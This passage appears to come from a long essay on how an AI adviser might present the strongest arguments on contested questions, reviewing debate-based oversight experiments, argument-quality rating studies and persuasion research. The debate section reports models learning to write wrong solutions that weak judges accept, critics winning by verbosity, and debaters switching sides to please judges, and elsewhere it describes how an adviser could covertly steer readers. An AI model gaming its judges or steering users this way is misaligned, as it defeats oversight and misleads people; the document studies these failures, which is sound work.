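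That figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models at a time, so seven of the eight scores in every comparison were still human. The rank correlation between all eight predicted scores in their results and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. Most of the gap comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which participants ranked second from bottom and Gemini's predictions ranked first. With only eight models, one large error can change the correlation a lot, but a company that relied on the predictions would still have picked the wrong model as the best at representing people.

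### What adherents can miss

Approval depends on what the adherents already know. Supporters of the height limit who had never heard the argument about land prices wouldn't miss it, and would approve a paragraph only about sunlight. Nomination has the same weakness, but collecting arguments from a hundred people is more likely to reach someone who has thought of it. An adviser can get some of the same benefit by checking its draft against arguments that people have written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* does this by breaking people's comments into separate claims and measuring how many of them a model's answer covers. It also finds that models cover fewer views once the user has revealed an opinion, so an adviser could pass an approval test that uses a neutral question but fail one that uses the questions people really ask.

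People who hold a view are also poor judges of how a text will affect someone undecided. They already believe the conclusion, so even a weak argument may seem obviously right to them. In Feinberg and Willer's experiments, most people who tried to persuade the other side used arguments that appealed to their own side. Participants in the 2026 study had to pick one of the two sides before they read anything, so undecided participants' ratings counted towards whichever side they picked.

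The study didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion either. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, June 2025), a research plan, had included asking people for their opinions before and after they read an answer, but the published study recorded each participant's position only once, beforehand. Two balanced answers could win identical approval while one moved a tenth of undecided readers towards the height limit and the other moved nobody. Stray might not object, since he thinks better arguments should persuade people as long as both sides agree that the presentation was fair. But an adviser who could choose freely between the two answers would still be steering the reader, even if both sides had judged each answer fair.

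An adviser can also get its account of a view approved and then arrange for the view to lose. It could show adherents an excellent paragraph on the argument about particular people, get their approval, and only then add the rebuttal about the ruined planet. Showing them the finished answer, with its rebuttals and in its final order, would prevent this. They could then reject the answer, though an approval test gives them no chance to reply to the rebuttal.

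## Letting rival advocates choose the arguments

Nomination and approval tests both need people to decide which arguments are good enough, either adherents who vote or a panel of raters. Another approach gives each side an advocate who gains by winning, and lets the advocates choose the arguments. An advocate is more likely to lose if she uses a weak argument when she has a better one available, so she has a reason to look for the best one, and nobody has to certify it as the strongest. She can also answer the other side's rebuttal, which adherents can't do in an approval test.

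Courts in the English-speaking world largely let rival advocates choose the arguments. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* describes each party's lawyers presenting evidence to a fairly passive judge and jury by questioning and cross-examining witnesses. The defence lawyer picks a defence without the judge ranking the options before the trial, and the prosecutor tries to refute it.

### AI debate

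*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest between AI models as a way to train them on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this zero-sum game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

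In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. Each gives the reply they expect to weaken the other's case most, rather than listing every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February.

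This partly answers the relocation argument. The judge in a debate can't see the objections that the debaters passed over, but can infer that if Bob had a better objection to Alaska, he would probably have used it.

The method works best when the debaters can narrow their dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob disagrees. The judge can't count them, but Alice can say how many there are in each half of the range, and Bob can say which half he thinks she has wrong. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees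 one model's answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

Unlike lawyers, the debaters in this proposal may choose which answer to defend, and may even agree. Many experimenters have assigned sides anyway.

### Which argument wins

An advocate looks for the argument most likely to persuade the particular judge after the other side has replied. Suppose she is arguing against the claim about future people before either a parent with no interest in philosophy or a moral philosopher. The figures below are invented and show her chances of winning with each objection.

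| Objection | Parent, no reply | Parent, after a reply | Philosopher, after a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to those near us | 60% | **55%** | 35% |
| Particular people | 25% | 25% | **60%** |
| Ignorance | **70%** | 30% | 15% |
| Tiny chances | 45% | 40% | 50% |

If nobody could answer her, she would give the parent the argument from ignorance. But her opponent would point out that ignorance doesn't make anyone's welfare less important, so she uses the argument about duties instead. Irving and colleagues hope competition will eliminate arguments like the first one, which are persuasive but don't support their conclusions.

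It hasn't found the best-supported argument, though. In the earlier invented scores, the best-supported argument was the one about particular people, which wins with the philosopher but mostly baffles the parent. Whoever picks the judge therefore has much of the influence the adviser had before. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) begins with a maxim of trial lawyers, "The case is won or lost in jury selection."

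When someone asks an AI system for advice, that person is the judge, so nobody chooses the judge. But they may then hear only arguments that suit their existing opinions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, researchers described to each model a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

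### How partisan lawyers search for evidence

The case for advocates depends on people looking harder when they want to win. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this by having 104 first-year law students investigate a fictional tavern stabbing. The only issue was whether the defendant had used reasonable force to defend himself.

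The students bought facts about the case with points, and each extra fact cost more than the last. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on their client winning. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, they bought 26 facts on average, while neutral students bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly.

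Partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues matched the students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers. Pairs of neutral students reported the evidence in almost the same balance as they had found it. Pairs of partisans did the same when the evidence was evenly balanced, but they turned a 25–75 split into about 36–64, because the one with the weaker case had kept buying facts. The judge would have received around 18 to 20 different facts, with no reliable difference between the arrangements.

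The shift towards the weaker side is useful if the investigators happened to find an unrepresentative set of facts, but if the facts were representative, it makes a lopsided case look closer than it is. An adviser who handed a question to rival advocates could likewise leave readers thinking it was nearly even when three-quarters of the evidence favoured one side.

The pairs with one partisan and one neutral student are a warning about half-measures. They turned an even split into 60–40 for the partisan's client. An adviser who let campaigners write one side's case and wrote the other side's case itself, in a spirit of fairness, might well favour the campaigners. (The students were choosing facts, though, and advocates may search for arguments differently.)

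### Experiments with AI debaters

The first strong results for debate between language models came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single model that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

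| Judges | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This is good evidence that persuasive skill can help the reader when the adviser faces an opponent. But when human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. These debaters had every reason to find the better evidence in the story, but they missed it.

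Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser with an assigned answer on all nine. It clearly beat an unaided judge only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks the benefit was small or absent. Much of the improvement in the story experiment may therefore have come from the judge seeing quotations from the story.

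Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the single adviser argued for the answer it believed. Judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped them catch many more of the wrong answers, though they also rejected a few more right ones. That seems worthwhile when an adviser is sincere but sometimes mistaken.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found evidence that a critic helps a judge only when it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, which may explain some of the mixed results. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than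 the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for the steelman requirement, because a single independent critique takes much less work than a debate and resembles an opposing case written by someone other than the adviser.

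The debaters in these experiments had instructions to argue well but no training in winning debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to debate by having it solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions before a weaker judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they included a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

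But in early trials, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge rewarded. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which they admit can keep a critic from explaining itself properly. They think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of such training unless someone restricts the players.

Human judges have weaknesses too. Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, in several versions of the experiment. In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is statistically significant, but the people who read debates started below the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin, so some of them might have improved just by guessing again. Pooling several people's verdicts,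 weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from 85% to 90%, but most of the others did not change significantly.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style, that side's share of verdicts rose by about nine percentage points, whether or not that side was right. They used only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Asking judges to look for physical evidence might help, although the people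 who focused on it may just have been better at solving the stories.

### Moral questions

All these accuracy figures depend on an answer key, which moral questions don't have. Moral debates also lack what makes debate work for prime numbers, a final claim that the judge can check. A debate about future people might narrow to whether a father may save his daughter and let two strangers drown, and the judge would have to rely on an intuition that another judge might not share. Irving and colleagues themselves ask whether debate could talk people out of moral sentiments that are wrong.

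*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports one of the few experiments on such questions. The same AI judge saw each question many times, with different models arguing each side. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this consistency. One side may also have had better arguments on most of the questions, and without an answer key it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

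If an organiser dropped the verdict and let readers draw their own conclusions from the debate, the advocates would have nothing to win. Their incentive to find good arguments would have to come from earlier training in which some other judge picked the winner.

### Unequal advocates and shared blind spots

Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger one might get away with lies its opponent can't refute. In the experiment on moral questions, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates against three other models. If o3 had always argued for one side, that side would have looked better than it was.

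The usual remedy is to have the same model argue both sides. This doesn't guarantee equal strength, because models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. The two advocates may also overlook the same things. Suppose a model misses a particular flaw one time in five. Two different models with that miss rate and unrelated weaknesses would both miss it one time in 25, but two copies of the same model could both miss it nearly one time in five. If the model never produces the argument that people have a right to keep what they earn, a debate about taxes between its copies will omit that argument, even if it would help one side win.

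Using different models as the advocates should help, though it brings back the problem of unequal skill. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that diversity helps among judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member AI panels from 58% to 64% when the panels mixed models and personas, but it did not improve panels of copies of a single model. None of these experiments tested whether rival advocates from different developers bring up more arguments than two copies of one model.

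People who hold each view could also serve as its advocates. They would know its arguments and, given what Nemeth found about sincere dissent, might be more convincing than an appointed opponent. But they would differ in skill even more than AI models do.

### Who writes the rules

Someone still has to set the question. If it is what governments should do for future people, instead of how much those people's welfare counts, the argument from ignorance could become the best objection. The organiser also decides how long the advocates speak and who speaks last, which can affect the verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at once, or holding the debate twice with the order reversed.

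Small changes to the rules can matter a lot. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The program arguing for the true digit won 74% of the time when its opponent could switch to a different false digit during the debate, and 89% when the opponent had to name its digit at the start.

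The organiser can publish such rules in advance and use them for every question, which makes them easier to check than an adviser's private choice of argument. But the organiser usually decides what the two sides are, and the advocates have no reason to correct a bad decision. For example, if one advocate argues for a three-storey height limit and the other for no limit, neither gains anything by mentioning that a five-storey limit might suit the town better.

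## Whether argument strength can be measured without taking sides

An adviser can use nomination, approval tests or debates to avoid ranking the arguments itself. It would need none of them if it could measure an argument's strength the way an engineer measures a beam's. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the measurement, and the relocation argument would fail because the adviser would have nothing to choose. Critics of the steelman requirement think no such measurement exists. Objectivists, who think some arguments are better than others no matter who judges them, reply that a rough one exists.

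### What "strong" could mean

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys what logicians and rhetoricians have meant by a good argument and sorts the answers into 15 qualities. It leaves out strength because its definition was too unclear. Writers on argument have never agreed on whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that should persuade them.

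An adviser could reasonably use any of five standards:

- **Soundness:** the conclusion follows from the premises, and the premises are true.
- **Evidential force:** the argument's evidence is much more probable if the conclusion is true than if it is false.
- **Survival of objections:** the argument withstands the known replies to it.
- **Power to persuade:** people who hear the argument change their minds.
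- **Importance to adherents:** the people who hold the view care about the argument.

Soundness can't rank arguments by strength, because an argument is either sound or it isn't. Hahn and Oaksford point out in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) that "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid but can't change anyone's mind. Many excellent arguments are unsound by this standard. For example, the evidence makes it overwhelmingly probable that smoking causes cancer, but doesn't logically entail it.

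People can agree that an argument is valid and still dispute its premises. The objection about particular people, for example, can be put in a valid form, but to call it sound, the adviser would have to decide that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular, and that claim is most of what the two sides disagree about.

Logicians who study everyday arguments often require only that the audience could reasonably believe the premises, not that the premises be true. An argument's strength then depends on the audience. Hahn and Oaksford borrow the example of an argument that abortion is bad because it kills a living human being, which is always bad. This may be adequate proof for someone who already thinks a fetus is a living human being, but it is weak for someone who doesn't.

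How well an argument survives objections depends on which objections people have thought of, so an argument nobody has attacked could look stronger than a famous one with many critics. The possible objections to an argument may be endless, so Wachsmuth and colleagues asked only whether a text rebutted the ones its author could have anticipated. Of the 304 short arguments they scored, 231 got the lowest mark for this and one got the highest.

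An outsider can measure the other two standards without having an opinion on the dispute, by counting the people an argument converts or by surveying adherents about how much it matters to them. But people can be persuaded by a misleading argument and can care a great deal about a bad one, so neither standard shows whether an argument is good. Measuring evidential force is the most promising attempt to avoid this problem.

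### The Bayesian measure

In Bayesian probability, a person's confidence in a claim is a number, and evidence changes it by a fixed rule. The rule multiplies the odds the person gave the claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced someone is after hearing an argument from how far the argument moved them, which they call its force. One measure of force, the likelihood ratio, gives "God exists, because God exists" a suitably low score because the argument adds no evidence and so leaves the odds unchanged.

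This approach also separates good and bad arguments that have the same form. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak, since we have no test that would reveal a ghost's absence. "This drug is safe, because nobody has seen it do harm" has the same form but can be quite strong. If a trial detects nine in ten toxic drugs and wrongly flags one in twenty safe ones, a clean result is 9.5 times as likely from a safe drug as from a toxic one. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extended this approach into a theory of argument strength and tested it on three classic fallacies.

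This measure is especially useful to an adviser because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how to rank the arguments. Suppose a sceptic gives a claim a 20% chance and a believer gives it 80%. An argument with a ratio of 3 would raise the sceptic's estimate to 43% and the believer's to 92%, while one with a ratio of 2 would raise them to 33% and 89%. The two would still be far apart on the claim, but both should judge the argument with the higher ratio to be stronger.

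This works only if people agree on the likelihoods. Suppose two residents, Priya and Tom, each think there is a 50% chance that a proposed three-storey height limit would push up rents. They hear two arguments and accept the facts in both. One is that a neighbouring town adopted a limit and its rents then rose faster than the region's. The other is that a developer has cancelled a block of flats because of the proposal.

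| Reader and argument | Chance of this evidence if the limit raises rents | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, neighbouring town | 60% | 20% | 3 | **75%** |
| Priya, cancelled flats | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| Tom, neighbouring town | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Tom, cancelled flats | 40% | 20% | 2 | **67%** |

Tom thinks towns adopt height limits when people are already flocking to them, so rents in the neighbouring town would probably have risen quickly anyway. He and Priya accept the same facts, start with the same confidence and calculate correctly, but they disagree about which argument is stronger.

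Hahn and Oaksford anticipate this. They write that two people will agree about which arguments are stronger unless they disagree about the reasons themselves, and consider this amount of relativity "both essential and just right". That may be true of a theory of reasoning, but it doesn't help an adviser who has to choose one argument for both Priya and Tom.

More evidence of the same sort would widen their disagreement. If rents had risen independently in five such towns, Priya would be over 99% confident and Tom 71%. But a different sort of evidence could reduce it. If a national government had imposed height limits on towns chosen at random, Tom's explanation would no longer apply, and he should give the results much the same likelihoods as Priya does.

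### How far people agree

Researchers who train computers to assess arguments have mostly avoided these problems by asking people which arguments they find better. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected 16,927 pairs of arguments from debate websites and had five people judge each pair. Both arguments in a pair were on the same side, because the researchers expected people's own opinions to distort comparisons across sides. An adviser choosing among objections to one claim also compares arguments on the same side.

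In one pair, both arguments supported compulsory physical education. One blamed 112,000 deaths on lack of exercise, and the other claimed, roughly, that some children understand nothing else, "especially rich children of rich parents". Four of the five judges preferred the argument that gave the number of deaths. The fifth called it a tie because neither argument cited evidence.

The pooled verdicts formed a surprisingly orderly ranking. Each topic had 529 pairs on average, of which Habernal and Gurevych set aside 129 as ties or unreliable judgments. They had to drop as few as 35 of the remaining 400 to eliminate every loop in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Objectivists can fairly say that whim alone would have produced many more loops.

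But a pooled ranking can be orderly even if the individuals behind it disagree a lot, and Habernal and Gurevych didn't report a standard measure of agreement. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) does report one. Ten people read each of 30,497 short arguments and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Their average agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same people agreed at 0.83 about which side an argument was on, so they were evidently reading carefully. Agreement was only 0.1 in an earlier experiment with the same question, although the paper reporting it, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), described the results as "surprisingly consistent" for such a subjective task.

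When Gretz and colleagues split each group of ten raters into two groups of five, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.42. By the usual formula for pooling raters, each panel would need about 60 people to raise the correlation to 0.9. Two large panels could therefore give an argument roughly the same score. But that score would be an average of what the kinds of people on those panels like, and a panel recruited elsewhere might like something else.

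Training helps raters agree, but only to a limited extent. Seven of the researchers in the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues first scored 20 comments using simple guidelines, and their agreement was no higher than 0.22 on any quality. After they rewrote the guidelines, three of them scored the 304 arguments from 1 to 3. On overall quality, the two who agreed most reached 0.51. All three gave the same score 44% of the time, and at least two did so 94% of the time, compared with the 78% expected if they had scored at random. The three gave one argument for banning plastic water bottles a 1, a 2 and a 3 for effectiveness.

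Agreement is no better among experts comparing professional-looking work. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators read 180 pairs of legal arguments written by AI models. Both arguments in each pair supported the same party in the same case. The experts agreed on which was more likely to persuade a judge in 100 pairs (56%), compared with about 90 expected by chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments also agreed 56% of the time.

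### AI models as judges of arguments

AI judges could at least apply a standard consistently. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best AI rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. On individual pairs, the models agreed with people at up to 0.49, about the human level, on a scale where 0 is chance.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge sided with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If two people agree 56% of the time, each sides with the majority at most about 67% of the time, so the AI judge was only slightly better than an ordinary participant.

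Consistency can also be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, but their agreement reflected a pattern common to the models rather than the human judgments. The researchers concluded that "reliability is not validity". Similarly, in the legal experts' comparison, AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, but neither expert did.

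An AI judge's ranking also depends on which standard it applies. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an AI judge rated the less persuasive arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, whether the models had debated an opponent or argued alone. A company that used such a judge would still have to decide whether "strongest" meant best supported or most persuasive.

### How prior belief affects the ratings

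Lord, Ross and Lepper, in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), chose 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. In 2014, other researchers repeated the experiment online with 118 people.

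| Raters | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Both times, each group thought the study that agreed with it was the better one. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) helps explain how this happens. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found the same pattern in two experiments with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People rated arguments they agreed with as stronger and mostly accepted them without much thought.

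So the make-up of a panel can decide which study wins. The study finding deterrence would win on any panel with more than about 37% death penalty supporters using the 1979 ratings, or about 46% using the 2014 ratings. An organiser who wanted a particular result could get it by recruiting a slightly different panel, without changing the studies or the scoring.

The 1979 experiment is more famous for finding that reading mixed evidence made both groups more extreme, but this result has held up less well. Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their views had changed, which people may not know. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found strongly biased ratings in four further studies, and again found polarisation in the changes people reported. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people with moderate views to an extreme. The original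 experiment also had no comparison group. When the researchers in 2014 gave randomly chosen groups different mixtures of evidence, the views of both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they got.

People can apparently call a study poor and still be influenced by it. If so, an organiser would get a less partisan measure by recording how much an argument changes people's views than by asking what they think of it. This would still measure persuasion, though, with all the drawbacks of that standard.

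The biased ratings may not be irrational. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that people can evaluate the same evidence without bias and still move further apart. Someone who is sure the oven is hot has reason to distrust a thermometer that reads 10 degrees, and someone with good grounds for believing in deterrence may likewise have reason to doubt a study that finds none. If they are right, a neutral measure is even harder to achieve, because training that might correct a bias would have nothing to correct in a reasonable disagreement.

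Objectivists have a better answer, which is that an adviser only needs to compare arguments on the same side. An adviser who opposes the death penalty might mark down every argument for it by about the same amount and still rank them correctly. That seems plausible when the arguments differ mainly in their evidence, but less likely when some depend on a premise the adviser rejects, such as a religious one, and others don't.

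### Excluding the feeble arguments

The objectivist's best evidence is that people agree much more when the gap in quality is large. Gretz and colleagues turned their ten verdicts on each argument into a score from 0 to 1, then showed other people pairs of arguments on the same side. When the scores were within 0.25 of each other, these people preferred the higher-scoring argument 66% of the time. The figure rose to 74% for gaps of up to 0.5 and 90% for gaps of up to 0.75. For larger gaps it was 100%. (These figures leave out pairs on which fewer than 70% of the new judges agreed, and fewer than 1% of all pairs had a gap above 0.75.)

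One of the worst arguments for banning payday loans, "i think the same as you, they should ban", scored 0.09, while an argument that the loans trap people in debt scored 1. People can tell these apart without a theory of argument, and anyone who says that all rankings are subjective has to explain why people agree so completely about them.

This matters because the strong form of the relocation argument depends on advisers passing off weak objections as the strongest. A panel that could reliably reject weak objections would stop them, even if it could not rank the good ones.

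However, advisers don't write like the worst contributors to that experiment. Many of the low-scoring arguments failed on grammar or relevance, faults that an AI model avoids almost automatically. Its weak objections would be fluent and on topic but flawed in their reasoning. The legal experts who agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs were reading prose of that kind, but they had to choose the better of two arguments and might have agreed more about whether either was hopeless. Researchers could test this fairly easily by mixing fluent but badly reasoned arguments with good ones and seeing whether people on both sides reject them.

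A panel would also need to avoid excluding arguments just because it dislikes their premises. The argument about abortion looks worthless to someone who rejects its claim about the fetus, but it is the main argument for many people who accept that claim. One safeguard would be to exclude an argument only if people who share its conclusion also think it is bad.

### Factual and moral questions

On a factual question with plenty of evidence, such as the one about the cracked bridge, the adviser has little discretion. Hahn and Oaksford note that enough suitable data will lead people to agree, whatever they believed at the start, provided nobody was completely certain.

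When the evidence is thin, as with Priya and Tom, the adviser still has to choose, but it can tell readers what the choice depends on. For example, it could write that the argument from the neighbouring town is stronger unless rents there were already rising. A reader who knows the town could then correct it. The adviser's discretion should shrink as people collect better evidence.

Moral questions are harder because people don't agree about what counts as evidence. For example, most people probably believe that a father should save his own daughter before two strangers. One reader may think that so many people would be unlikely to believe this if we had no special duties to those close to us. If she puts the chance of such wide agreement at 90% if the duties exist and 30% if they don't, the likelihood ratio for her is 3. Another reader may think evolution would have given parents this feeling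 whether or not the duties exist. He puts the chance at 90% in both cases, so for him the ratio is 1 and the argument has no force.

Tom and Priya could look for towns that had a height limit imposed on them. These two readers can study how the feeling evolved, but they can't compare a world that has special duties with one that doesn't. They may never agree on the likelihoods, and an adviser who calls the argument strong or weak has taken a side between them. (This difference between factual and moral questions comes from how the Bayesian measure works, not from the rating studies. The topics that Habernal and Gurevych used ranged from abortion to whether Firefox is better than Internet Explorer.)

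A screen for feeble arguments would still be useful on moral questions. An adviser discussing future people could use any of the four objections, but it couldn't present a feeble one as the strongest. Suppose those four objections would leave a reader who began at 50% somewhere between 27% and 40%. The adviser's choice could then change the reader's final opinion by up to 13 points, compared with 51 in the earlier example under the rule without a screen, and 23 with no rule. The 40% is invented, and the real range depends on how far people's opinions move when they read one good argument instead of another.

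## How far the choice, wording and order of arguments change opinions

After ruling out weak arguments, an adviser can still choose among several good ones. If readers form much the same opinion whichever one they read, the adviser's hidden judgment matters little, and critics of the steelman requirement are worrying about a small problem. Researchers have studied the effects of such choices for about a century, mostly by giving people different versions of a message and asking for their opinions afterwards.

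The largest collection of results is encouraging for defenders of the requirement. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 earlier reviews covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each review concerned one choice a writer can make, such as whether to tell a story or cite a source. O'Keefe and Hoeken expressed the difference between two versions of a message as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when both persuade equally well. The median was about 0.10, which they compare to the difference between scoring 133 and 136 on a scale like IQ.

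These are the choices most relevant to an adviser. The last column shows where 95% of similar future studies should find the true effect.

| Choice | Studies | Participants | Average *r* | IQ-style points | Expected range of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence or less | 31 | 4,697 | 0.225 | 7 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 1,684 | 0.190 | 6 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Vivid or plain writing | 37 | 4,468 | 0.150 | 5 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
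| Argument spelled out or left implicit | 18 | 2,845 | 0.138 | 4 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Sources named or omitted | 13 | 2,106 | 0.072 | 2 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Strong or mild language | 15 | 3,864 | 0.018 | under 1 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Benefits of acting or costs of not acting | 165 | 50,780 | 0.016 | under 1 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Both sides or one | 107 | 20,111 | −0.002 | 0 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

(The row on benefits and costs concerns appeals such as "exercise and you'll live longer" and "don't exercise and you'll die sooner". It doesn't cover describing one operation by its survival rate or its death rate, which is a different kind of framing.)

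A difference of three points is trivial for one reader but can matter across a population. Suppose opinions on a ballot measure follow a bell curve around an even split. If half the voters read the more persuasive version of a typical message and half read the less persuasive one, about 54% of the first group and 46% of the second would be in favour. With strong and weak arguments, the figures would be 58% and 42%. Real campaigns would probably achieve much less, because voters hear from other people and have time to forget. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that the averages may be inflated if studies with small effects were less likely to reach the reviews, though they accept that small effects can decide a close election.

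Covering both sides in a message makes no difference on average, but in a particular case it could help or hurt by more than the typical choice about a message does. O'Keefe and Hoeken tried to predict when each version would work better from features of the message and the audience, with little success. An adviser relying on general rules of persuasion therefore can't steer people very reliably. An AI company could do better by testing several versions of an answer on thousands of users and keeping the one that changed their opinions most.

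An adviser also makes several of these choices at once. It could give its own side more evidence, more vivid examples and named sources, while leaving the other side's argument half explained. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence that the effects of such choices add up, though if they did, the total would be well over ten points. In related research on changing people's behaviour, combined methods have done better than single ones in some studies, worse in others, and about the same in the rest.

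### Strong and weak arguments in competition

The row on strong and weak arguments is the closest to an adviser's choice of objection. O'Keefe (2002) says in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* that the strong arguments in such experiments typically have good evidence, important consequences and sound reasoning, while the weak ones have poor evidence or concern trivial matters. Argument strength changes opinions more among people who think hard about a message, for instance because the topic affects them personally. So an adviser's choice of argument may most affect the readers who take its answer most seriously.

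Most of these experiments gave people arguments for one side only. In research published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when arguments compete. In one experiment, people read about a proposal to limit urban growth. The strong argument for it was that it would preserve open space, and the weak one was that it would build a sense of community. The strong argument against it was its economic cost, and the weak one was that voters weren't competent to decide such a complicated matter.

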